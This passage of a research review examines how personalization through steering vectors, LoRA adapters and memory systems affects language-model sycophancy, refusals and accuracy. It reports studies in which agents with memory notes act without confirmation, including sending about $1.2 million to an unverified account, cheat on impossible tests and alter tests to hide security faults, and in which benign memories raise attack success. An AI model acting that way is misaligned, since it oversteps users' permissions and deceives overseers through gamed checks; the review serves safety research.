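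Steering confirmed the difference. In Gemma, either vector changed both kinds of sycophancy about equally well. In Llama, the opinion vector moved the rate of opinion sycophancy over a range of 59 percentage points, but factual sycophancy over only 11. The factual vector moved factual sycophancy by 22 points and opinion sycophancy by 19.

Using the two vectors separately also worked better in Llama than using one combined vector. While keeping replies usable, Baez and colleagues reduced opinion sycophancy to as low as 7% with separate vectors and 14% with the combined one. For factual sycophancy, the lowest rates were 9% and 11%. A safety result for an agreeable vector in Llama therefore may not hold for the same kind of vector in Gemma, even if the provider builds both from the same examples.

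### A failure to find a direction in small models

Some models may have no useful direction to steer. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. When a user challenged a correct answer to a trivia question, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When the same challenges followed a wrong answer, the models switched to the correct one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

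The researchers looked for a direction that could predict, just before the model replied, whether it would give in. They measured how well it predicted this with AUROC, the probability that the direction gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case of giving in than to a randomly chosen case of holding firm. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and they decided in advance that a usable direction must reach 0.70.

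An early trial on Qwen scored 0.81, but it tested the direction on the same examples used to compute it. On new questions, the best scores in the full study were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama. The method itself worked, since it perfectly detected whether a prompt contained a challenge. Because neither direction reached 0.70, Aamir and Bin Adil did not test steering.

Larger models have given better results. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, report steerable sycophancy directions in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Size may not be the only reason, because they computed their directions from models agreeing with opinions, not from models abandoning facts. Timing could also matter, because Baez and colleagues read the activations after the model had replied, when the text already showed whether it had given in. This is easier than predicting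 beforehand whether it will give in.

The kind of pressure also affected how often the small models gave in. Qwen gave in more often to a plain "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal (49.7% against 37.7%), while Llama gave in more often to the emotional appeal (52.4% against 37.8%). Tests of whether a model holds its position should therefore include several kinds of objection, particularly if the provider has tuned the assistant to respond warmly to feelings.

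### What this means for a warm or agreeable vector

Praise and sycophantic agreement have largely separate directions in the models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested, so a vector could in principle make replies warmer without changing the model's judgments. An "agreeable" vector is riskier because it is partly meant to increase agreement.

A vector built from a real user's preferences may well combine warmth with agreement with false claims. Suppose a provider takes the average activations for replies our user liked and subtracts the average for replies she disliked, and she tended to like replies that told her she was right. In a toy model with one number for warmth and one for agreement, the replies she liked average (5, 3) and the others (2, 1). The vector is then (3, 2), which raises both. The provider could instead compare a warm and a curt reply that both tell her worn brakes are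 dangerous. If those give (5, 1) and (2, 1), the vector is (3, 0), which raises only warmth.

Matching the verdicts in this way is a sensible precaution, but it can't guarantee safety because, as with refusal, later layers might turn added warmth into agreement even if the vector itself contains no agreement. The provider would still need to measure all four kinds of honesty, as well as agreement with true statements, and compare the results with those from a prompt that makes the replies equally warm. It would also need to check refusals, since Li and Kasneci's sycophancy vector weakened them.

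A literature search found no study that built a steering vector from a real user's preferences and tested it for honesty or sycophancy, although one may exist. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests sycophancy under personalization, but it personalizes the model through text in the model's context. It labels each user claim by its validity, the stakes and how open the question is, so that the grader can distinguish appropriate agreement from agreement with a user who needed correcting. Researchers could use the same labels to test a user's vector. Experiments that make models warmer through fine-tuning, or that study sycophancy in models with memory, can suggest what to look for, but they can't show how a steering vector would affect a model.

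## Fine-tuning experiments: what adapters do to refusals and accuracy

An adapter personalizes a model by changing its weights. Before most of the work on steering appeared, researchers already knew that such changes could weaken refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models on ordinary, harmless data, and both then answered many more harmful requests.

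The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, a similar collection about images. After one pass through the data, each model answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies with the worst rating.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
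| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Training on a small number of deliberately harmful examples did far more damage than training on harmless data. Adding refusal examples to the harmless data helped only partly. After training on Alpaca, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses was 31.8% without refusal examples, 21.8% with 250 of them, and 22.1% with 1,000.

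These Llama-2 results come from changing all of the model's weights. In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA adapters for the same model on Alpaca, and the attack success rate rose from 0% to 23.7% at rank 16. They used different requests and a different judge, so the two increases can't be compared directly, but training only an adapter doesn't prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals.

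Later work shows that the damage varies widely between models. In *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), training Llama-3-8B on Alpaca at a suitable learning rate raised attack success by only about three percentage points. Studies from 2025 and 2026 also traced some apparent losses of safety to faulty measurement. Other findings from those years show that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate, even if it still refuses harmful requests.

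### How harmless training can erode refusal

Fine-tuning looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that makes the training answers more likely. It minimizes

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where θ is the original weights, sᵢ is a system prompt, uᵢ is a user's message and aᵢ is the desired answer. If none of the answers is a refusal, this sum gets no worse when the model stops refusing. Providers usually teach a model to refuse before customers fine-tune it, and don't repeat that training afterwards. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for testing defences, points out that they are implicitly assuming the refusals will survive.

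A toy example shows how fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. Suppose a model gives each request a refusal score, adding 0.5 if the request asks how to do something and 2 if it sounds dangerous, and refuses when the total is 2.2 or more. A dangerous how-to question scores 2.5, so the model refuses it. If training on harmless how-to questions with helpful answers lowers the how-to weight from 0.5 to −0.1, the dangerous question scores 1.9 and the model answers it.

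Li, Si and colleagues make a similar argument mathematically. Let X be one layer's inputs for the harmless training examples, and let G be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weights is then GXᵀ, so it depends directly on the harmless inputs. Let W_S be the part of the weights that responds most to harmful requests. If harmless inputs also activate it, so that ‖W_S X‖ > γ, then

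‖W_S (GXᵀ)ᵀ‖ > γ σ_min(G),

where σ_min(G) is the smallest singular value of G. Whenever the right-hand side is above zero, training on harmless data also pushes on the weights that detect harm.

The inequality guarantees almost nothing if σ_min(G) is close to zero. It also doesn't give the direction of the push, so harmless training could in principle strengthen refusal. In the toy example, every training answer is a helpful one, which suggests why the push often weakens refusal.

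Li, Si and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the original Llama-2's activations to separate harmful requests with safe replies from harmless exchanges. On the LoRA-trained model's activations, its accuracy was more than 10% lower at every layer. The activations had therefore changed, although a newly trained classifier might still have separated the two groups.

### Constraining the update

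SaLoRA, the method that Li, Si and colleagues propose, blocks the adapter from changing a layer's output in the directions most active on harmful requests. It replaces the usual update BA with CBA, where

C = I − UUᵀ.

The columns of U are the 32 directions that account for most of the layer's output on harmful requests with safe replies. Multiplying by C removes these directions, just as one would remove a single refusal direction from a steering vector, but it does so throughout training, so the adapter can learn its task in the directions that remain.

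Safe LoRA instead corrects an adapter after training. It needs the model's weights from before and after its developer trained it to be a safe assistant, and calculates for each layer

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned and C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

The software compares the adapter's update, ΔW, with CΔW, which keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along directions the safety training changed. Where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold, the software replaces ΔW with CΔW.

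SaLoRA keeps the update out of directions linked to safety, while Safe LoRA moves it towards them. Multiplying by Safe LoRA's C also changes the size of the update, so some of the method's benefit may come from weakening the adapter in the corrected layers. Because of this, and because the two methods rest on nearly opposite ideas, a good result for either is only weak evidence for its explanation of why refusals fail.

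The table shows attack success rates from Li, Si and colleagues' tests on plain harmful requests, after training on Alpaca at rank 16.

| Model | Original | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

In the main comparison, SaLoRA was more accurate than ordinary LoRA. Llama-2-7B averaged 62.9% on eight commonsense tests with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA at rank 16. The harmful requests used to calculate U and those used to test safety both came from AdvBench, which makes the safety test easier. The main experiments also didn't measure false refusals, so it is unclear whether Mistral became better at recognizing harm or just refused more.

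Hsu and colleagues report much better results for Safe LoRA than those in the table. Llama-2-7B's average harmfulness on the five-point scale was 1.06 before training on Alpaca, 2.25 after training with LoRA, and 1.09 after training with Safe LoRA. When the training data were harmless dialogue summaries, Safe LoRA cut attack success from 9.7% to 3.9% without lowering the quality score, and corrected only about 11% of the adapted layers. Llama-3-8B needed corrections to about 35%. The right threshold evidently depends on the model, which may explain part of the difference from the table's results.

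A provider with many users could calculate SaLoRA's C once and reuse it, because C depends on the model and the harmful requests but not on the user. However, the method doubles the storage per adapter, because the software must also keep the adapter's starting values. The 8.4 MB adapter from the storage example would take about 16.8 MB.

### Safety scores and capability

An adapter can look safe because it has learned very little. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should first choose training settings that teach the model its task, then measure safety. Comparing personalization methods at matched strength serves the same purpose.

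The researchers trained LoRA adapters for four models on five harmless datasets, with four settings and up to five passes through the data. Each model then received 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks. The table shows the results for school mathematics, using the most accurate version of each adapter.

| Model | Accuracy on the task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.7% → 35.8% | 9.4% → 11.2% |
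| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% → 68.5% | 5.1% → 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% → 72.8% | 27.0% → 8.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.4% → 76.8% | 6.8% → 7.0% |

Three models became slightly less safe and one became much safer. Across the experiments, safety generally fell during the first two training passes and then recovered, for unknown reasons. A provider that stops training early to protect refusals could therefore get a model that is both less safe and less capable.

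The most alarming scores came from models fine-tuned on multiple-choice science questions, which had learned to answer everything with a single letter. Attack success rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in Qwen3-4B and from 6.8% to 35.8% in Qwen3-8B, but Llama Guard, the model that judged the replies, labelled many of these letters unsafe even though they contained no dangerous instructions. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of the replies too.

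Even when a model's text is coherent, the choice of test can change whether fine-tuning appears to make it safer or less safe. Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics was safer than the original model on one benchmark and less safe on another. Scoring responses for refusal also gave different results from scoring them for harm, partly because a model can answer a dangerous question safely, for example by explaining the risks.

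Vishnubhotla and colleagues also retested Safe LoRA, measuring accuracy as well as safety. On a harder science dataset, its safest version cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-1B from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%. On Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 77.7% to 67.8% and the attack success rate rose slightly, from 5.7% to 6.6%. Safe LoRA can help, but a provider would have to check it separately for each model and dataset.

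### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) tested whether this depends on the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws without mentioning them, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code.

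With a rank-32 LoRA adapter, 3.41% of the chat model's answers were coherent and misaligned. When training changed all the weights, the share was 0.34%. The corresponding rates after training on secure code were only 0.1% to 0.2%. The spread also depended on rank, although each rank below had only one training run:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% |
| 32 | 5.1% |
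| 64 | 1.3% |

According to Drake and Eberstadt, a low-rank adapter has too little room to learn the habit of writing insecure code separately, so it strengthens a direction already in the model that produces many kinds of bad behaviour, including insecure code. Training all the weights leaves enough room to learn the habit separately.

This would matter for personalization, since per-user adapters usually have a low rank to save space. But the result held only in some settings. Misalignment did not spread in one of the five LoRA runs on the chat model, and it did not peak at low ranks in the 7B and 14B models. When the training data was openly bad medical advice, LoRA and full fine-tuning both spread misalignment widely, to 25.1% and 22.1% of answers. With good medical advice, 1% or less of answers were misaligned under either method, so a low rank alone did not cause the problem.

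Rank had no consistent effect on refusals in the SaLoRA experiments. Raising it from 16 to 32 in ordinary LoRA increased attack success from 23.7% to 31.7% in Llama-2-7B but lowered it from 11.7% to 8.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy can also spread beyond the topic a model was trained on. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a roughly regular relationship between how sycophantic models become on medical advice, their training topic, and how sycophantic they become in four other areas.

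### Training models to be warm

The fine-tuning experiment closest to the case of the user who wants short, warm replies changed the tone of the training data while trying to preserve its content. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT in a warmer style. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives the instructions, which were to preserve every fact, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend.

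They trained five models on the rewritten replies. Four were open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters and rank-8 LoRA adapters. The fifth was GPT-4o, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Each model then answered questions with checkable answers, and its error rate rose by these averages:

| Test | Increase in errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedQA) | 8.6 |
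| Common false beliefs (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the increase was 7.4 points. The paper's summary cites increases of 10 to 30 points, which are larger than the average on any of these tests without added context. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. Testing only neutral questions would therefore have underestimated the problem for people who confide in the model.

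Warmth training also increased sycophancy. When users included a wrong answer with their question, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was 12.1 points when users also expressed an emotion.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below, so the warmth probably caused the damage. This is mildly reassuring about our user's wish for brevity, since the cold replies were also concise.

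The researchers then gave the original versions of these three models a system prompt with the same instructions for warmth. The prompt also reduced accuracy, but the drops were smaller and less consistent. The largest, up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B, came when the user stated a false belief. This favours prompts over adapters, but the same instructions may not have made the replies equally warm under both methods. The prompt may have reduced accuracy less simply because it added less warmth.

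### Do warm models still refuse?

Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused plain harmful requests about as often as the originals, and most kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics. A provider that ran only those tests would have missed the loss of accuracy. The training data may have helped protect refusals, because the researchers made refusals one of six equally sampled types of conversation.

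Fine-tuning preserved refusals less well in a follow-up on four smaller models. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters on replies rewritten by the same method. On 300 harmful requests, the attack success rate rose in two models and fell in the other two. Training on an existing collection of emotional conversations raised the rate more, from 40% to 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 60% to 88% in Mistral-7B.

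Cheung and Yang reduced the harm by changing both sides of the training conversations. They made the users blunter and more sceptical, and the assistant's replies warm but calming. Attacks then succeeded less often against all four models, which still became warmer than the originals. A model probably needs examples of being kind to someone without giving in to them.

The size of the improvement is less certain. Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 94% before any training, compared with 1.4% for the chat version in the SaLoRA tests, so this experiment may provide little evidence about a model that already refuses well. One of the replies presented as a warm refusal only apologizes for not understanding the request and offers to help if the user explains. Some of the gain may therefore come from confused or evasive replies.

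### Adapters trained on one person's history

All this evidence comes from adapters trained for a task or a style. A literature search found no test of refusals, honesty or sycophancy in adapters trained on real users' histories.

Research on per-user adapters has focused mainly on whether they work and what resources they need. Sui and colleagues, for example, did not test refusals. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (2026) compares adapters trained for each user with adapters generated by another network, and judges both by whether they outperform one adapter shared by all users. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) warns that personalization may amplify a wrongly inferred preference and recommends that safety rules override user preferences, but this advice is not a test result.

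The closest evidence on per-user adapters comes from reward models, which score replies but don't write them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of personalizing reward models, including a separate model for each user. Scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. This is a reason to test per-user adapters, but it doesn't estimate their failure rate, because two of the three datasets used simulated preferences and a reward model's mistakes may not appear in a chatbot's replies.

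A user's adapter could be safer or less safe than a task adapter. Training on a few dozen emails might change the weights too little to affect refusals, or the adapter might overfit to the emails. The emails would rarely contain a refusal, so training on them would do little to preserve the model's refusals. The common scheme also runs each user's adapter together with a shared task adapter, and nobody has measured whether their effects on safety add up.

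An average attack success rate could hide the worst cases. Suppose a provider has 1,000 users and the rate is normally 2%. If ten users' adapters raised the rate for those users to 80%, the average would rise to only 2.78%.

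## Experiments with memory: when true facts about a user weaken caution

Adding a memory system can weaken a model's safeguards, even though it only adds text to the context and doesn't change the weights. The text is usually true and harmless, such as a note that the user hikes or is short of money. In experiments published in 2026, models usually answered harmful requests more often with such facts than without them. In other tests, agents with memory skipped more safety checks.

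### How a memory reaches the model

Most memory systems work in four steps:

1. *Write.* A model turns part of a conversation into a fact, summary or note.
2. *Store.* Software saves the text, usually with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. *Retrieve.* When the user sends a new message, the software computes its embedding and looks for the most similar memories.
4. *Insert.* The software places the best matches in the model's context, next to the message.

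*Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual measure as the cosine similarity between the message's embedding and the memory's. The software keeps the k memories with the highest scores.

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one for money and one for cars. The user who wants short, warm replies asks whether she can save money by putting off her brake repair, and her question has the embedding (4, 3). A memory that she prefers cheap options is (1, 0) and scores 0.8. A memory that her car failed its last inspection is (0, 1) and scores 0.6. If k is 1, the software inserts the memory about cheap options and leaves out the one about the failed inspection.

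A memory can be similar to a request because both are about the same subject, even if the memory should not affect the answer. Zhang and colleagues call a memory admissible for a request if it should affect the answer, and they define a failure as an inadmissible memory that ranks in the top k.

A memory can be applied where it doesn't belong, an error of scope, because of a mistake in writing, storing, retrieving or using it. A model might write "always wants the cheapest option" after a user asks for one cheap train ticket. The note might stay in storage after she finds a better-paid job. The software might retrieve it for a question about brakes, and the model might then treat it as a reason to play down the danger. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later decision.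 Most memory systems check only whether a memory matches the subject before they insert it.

### The same harmful requests, with and without memories

In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, PS-Bench, to measure how ordinary memories affect refusals. They loaded the conversation histories of ten fictional users, which covered hobbies, work and plans, into five memory systems. Each system supplied three memories with every harmful request. For comparison, the same models received the same requests and general prompt without any information about the user.

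The 750 requests came mostly from existing safety tests and covered eight categories, including hate speech, self-harm and financial crime. An automatic judge labelled the unsafe answers and agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample of 160. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over categories and users.

| Model | No memory | LDAgent | A-Mem | Mem0 | MemOS | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
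| GPT-4o | 14.50% | 28.55% | 24.51% | 27.08% | 28.08% | 29.33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.13% | 28.05% | 29.66% | 26.79% | 28.73% | 28.46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.75% | 23.00% | 20.88% | 19.89% | 23.18% | 24.91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.63% | 15.28% | 22.23% | 13.95% | 18.53% | 20.55% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00% | 30.93% | 28.61% | 21.41% | 26.23% | 28.65% |

The rate rose in all 25 combinations. Guo and colleagues summarize the increases as 15.8% to 243.7%, but these are relative changes, calculated as

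(rate with memory − rate without) / rate without.

The largest increase was for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent, where the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers went from 9.00% to 30.93%, a rise of 21.9 percentage points, or 243.7% in relative terms. The smallest was for GPT-4o-mini with Mem0, where the share went from 23.13% to 26.79%, a rise of 3.7 points, or 15.8% in relative terms.

The same absolute increase is a larger percentage change when a model starts out safer. A-Mem raised Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe answers by 158% and MemU raised GPT-4o's by 102%, yet GPT-4o gave more additional unsafe answers (14.8 per 100 requests, against 13.6). Memory also removed most of the difference in safety between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was 8.6 points safer without memory, but slightly less safe with LDAgent or MemU.

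The rate of unsafe answers changed far more in some categories than on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of self-harm requests without memory and 30.8% with LDAgent, although knowing a user well ought to make an assistant more careful about self-harm.

Attacks generally succeeded more often when the model had more personal information about the user. In GPT-4o-mini with LDAgent, the average attack success rate was 25.05% with one memory and 31.18% with ten. Adding a standing profile of the user to the usual three memories raised the rate from 28.05% to 33.64%, a larger increase than going from three memories to ten. The way a system writes its memories may also matter. Mem0, which stores relatively abstract facts, caused the smallest rise in attack success in four of the five models.

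*Beyond Similarity* extends the test to newer models, with less certain results. Across four memory systems, attack success rose from 0% to 11.2–14.0% in GPT-5.1, from 2.0% to 8.3–11.5% in Gemini 3 Pro, and from 0% to 17.5–22.0% in Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Zhang and colleagues present the memories as harmless-looking facts planted by a malicious user, and use a different judge.

Their figures for GPT-4o-mini are also puzzling. The rates with A-Mem, Mem0 and MemOS match the PS-Bench results to one decimal place, but the rate without memory is 2.5%, compared with 23.13% in PS-Bench. A different judge would be unlikely to change only the baseline. The comparison for that model may therefore mix two set-ups, which would exaggerate the effect of memory.

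### When a memory makes a request look justified

Guo and colleagues attribute the rise to *intent legitimation*, in which the model infers a harmless purpose from harmless personal context, so a harmful request looks justified. In one of their examples, the model treated a dangerous question about fire as one about campfires because the user had a history of hiking, though nobody had planted the memories or disguised the request.

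Models can make a similar mistake without memory. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in models' written reasoning, describes "intent rationalization", in which a model settles on a charitable explanation of who is asking and why, then uses it to justify complying. Memory may make this easier by supplying true details about the user to support that explanation.

If memories weaken safeguards by making harmful requests seem justified, memories that fit a request should weaken them most. To test this, Guo and colleagues generated extra conversations about irritability, depression, disease, money trouble and loneliness. For each theme, they added five conversations to the histories of two users whose characters suited it, and left the harmful requests unchanged. Attack success rose mainly in the categories that matched the theme, and stayed level or fell in many others. The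 overall rate for GPT-4o with LDAgent rose only from 28.55% to 29.19%.

This pattern supports the explanation, because a longer prompt alone should not have a larger effect in matching categories. The main experiment can't rule out an effect of prompt length, since its baseline omitted the memories without substituting neutral text. But with only two users per theme, some of the pattern could come from differences between the users.

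The effect of memory did differ widely between users when the requests drew on their lives. Guo and colleagues had a language model write 1,986 harmful requests tailored to particular users' histories. Qwen3-235B answered 11.4% of them unsafely without memory and 25.4% with it, averaged over three memory systems. For a user who had lost several people close to her and relied on the assistant for emotional support, the rate rose from 15.8% to 37.1%. For another user, it rose from 9.7% to 15.3%. The first user may also be the more vulnerable of the two.

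Personal context can also make models more cautious. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested tool-using models on 176 tasks, in harmful and harmless versions. Some prompts began with a short biography of a project coordinator who liked reading and films. The biography generally made models refuse more and complete less of the harmful work. Adding that the user had a mental health condition often strengthened this effect, but the changes were modest and not always reliable.

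The models also did less of the harmless work. GPT-5.2's score on harmless tasks fell from 62.3% to 55.7% with the biography and to 51.9% with the mention of mental health. A liking for films is unrelated to most harmful tasks and doesn't help justify them, whereas PS-Bench's systems retrieved memories because they resembled the request. That difference could explain why the results are opposite, but nobody has tested both kinds of context in one experiment.

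### The model's picture of its user

Memory is text, but it affects refusal through the same activations that steering changes. Guo and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B's activations for harmful and harmless requests and found a direction that separated the two. When A-Mem added memories to harmful requests, the activations moved towards the harmless end of that direction. This fits intent legitimation, but any harmless text might have a similar effect.

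*User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looks more directly at how models represent their users. It divides the representation into knowledge, intent, emotion and belief. Each part occupies a small subspace (a few related directions in activation space) instead of one general "user" direction. Where a prompt's activations lay along these directions predicted whether the model would refuse it. Moving the activations along them changed the model's inferred profile of the user.

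A prediction of this kind doesn't prove that the profile causes the refusal, since a dangerous request may produce both a suspicious profile and a refusal. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, separated the two by changing the profile and keeping the request fixed. Their method compresses a model's activations after a conversation into 128 numbers. It trains the compression so that a copy of the model that never saw the conversation can use those numbers to give the same answers about the user. To edit the profile, the software adds

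h′ = h + αBΔv,

where Δv is the change in the 128 numbers, for example from harmful to harmless intent, and B converts it back to the size of the residual stream. This is activation steering applied to what the model infers about its user.

Editing the inferred intent changed whether the model refused the same harmful request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the edits changed the model's answers about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, but also changed its answers about other attributes 37% of the time. Still, the result makes it plausible that a memory can weaken refusal by changing what the model infers about the user. It also fits the finding in *Who's asking?* that a model answered dangerous questions more readily when it took the user to be altruistic rather than selfish.

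### Can personal context justify an answer?

Some of this behaviour could be reasonable. A nurse has good reasons to ask about dangerous doses, and a security engineer may need to know how an attack works. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that refusal can depend on when, for whom and under what policy an action is permissible. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging security requests partly by their offensive risk, defensive benefit and how often legitimate users would make them.

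But a fact about the user should change the decision only if it is evidence about her purpose. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds of harm after = odds of harm before × P(fact | harmful purpose) / P(fact | harmless purpose).

Suppose 20% of the people who send a certain request mean harm, which is odds of 1 to 4. If hiking is equally common among those who mean harm and those who don't, a memory that the user hikes should leave the estimate at 20%. If clinical jobs are nine times as common among those who don't mean harm, a memory that the user has one should lower the odds to 1 to 36, or about 3%. That may still be too high for the most dangerous requests.

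The fact also has to be true, and a memory system usually relies on the user's own claims. Anyone could tell an assistant over several weeks that they work in a laboratory. *SudoBench* (2026) tests an alternative in which software gives an agent the request's authentication status and the caller's role and permissions. In an audit of 500 correct refusals, 71.8% cited this information, 10.0% rested on unrelated reasons and the rest were ambiguous, so a correct refusal doesn't always mean that the model used the authorization. Even so, authenticated roles and permissions are a better basis than remembered remarks for giving professionals more access.

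The objection does apply to part of PS-Bench. In its privacy category, the assistant fails if it tells a user the address she gave it earlier, which she may have every right to ask for. Some requests in other categories are mild enough that a careful answer might do little harm. But the privacy category doesn't explain the largest rise, which was for DeepSeek-V3.2 with LDAgent. There, the privacy rate fell from 22% to 21% while the rates in all seven other categories rose.

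### The Memory Trap: small permissions in serious tasks

Memory can also cause harm when the user asks for nothing dangerous. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) write their own notes. In a typical case, an agent asked for confirmation before deleting some test results, and the user replied, "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent recorded that the user did not want to confirm actions. In a later session, it applied a payment configuration that sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. It did so in all ten runs with the note and in none of the ten without it.

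Liang and colleagues distinguish errors in writing a memory from errors in using one. A *write-time* error occurs when the wording of the saved note covers situations that the user's original instruction did not, as when "don't ask about this deletion" becomes "don't ask". If acting without asking is safe only during clean-ups, an agent that follows the shortened note exactly will act harmfully on every other task. A *read-time* error occurs when the agent applies a note to situations that its wording doesn't cover.

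To measure this, Liang and colleagues created notes from 20 minor coding chores, using six ways for the user to dismiss a request for confirmation. They then gave the agents 200 simulated high-stakes tasks in which checking the details revealed a reason to consult the user. A model judge rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9. The table shows how often agents went ahead without asking in the 100 everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit. When agents had notes, their rates in the 100 coding tasks were within nine percentage points of these.

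| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The transcript preserved exactly what the user had said and when, so the increases in that column come from errors the models made when reading it. For most models, the note increased unsafe actions more than the transcript did, which suggests that writing the note also introduced errors. GPT-5.6, the only model from another developer, also took more unsafe actions with its own notes.

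The newer models in each Claude family were less affected by the notes in this test, but Liang and colleagues conclude from another test that stronger Sonnet and Opus models cheat more with memory. Agents first made ten legitimate repairs to outdated software tests, then faced tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. Notes from the repairs raised the cheating rate by 4 percentage points in Sonnet 4.6, 16 in Sonnet 5, 19 in Opus 4.7 and 45 in Opus 4.8, which went from 29% to 74%. The rate for Fable 5, the strongest model, rose only from 18% to 19%.

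Those figures count unfinished runs as honest, which makes the trend with model ability look more regular than it is. Among finished runs, Opus 4.8 still had the largest rise, from 60% to 95%, but Opus 4.7 rose only from 88% to 95% and Fable 5 from 22% to 34%. Greater ability therefore doesn't reliably reduce or worsen a model's misuse of its memories.

The same habit could hide security faults. In another 50 cases, a test correctly detected a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82% of runs with notes from ten repairs, Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. Fable 5 did so in 5% of runs with the notes and none without. Notes written after users asked for kindness also biased some later judgments of those users' work, a form of sycophancy.

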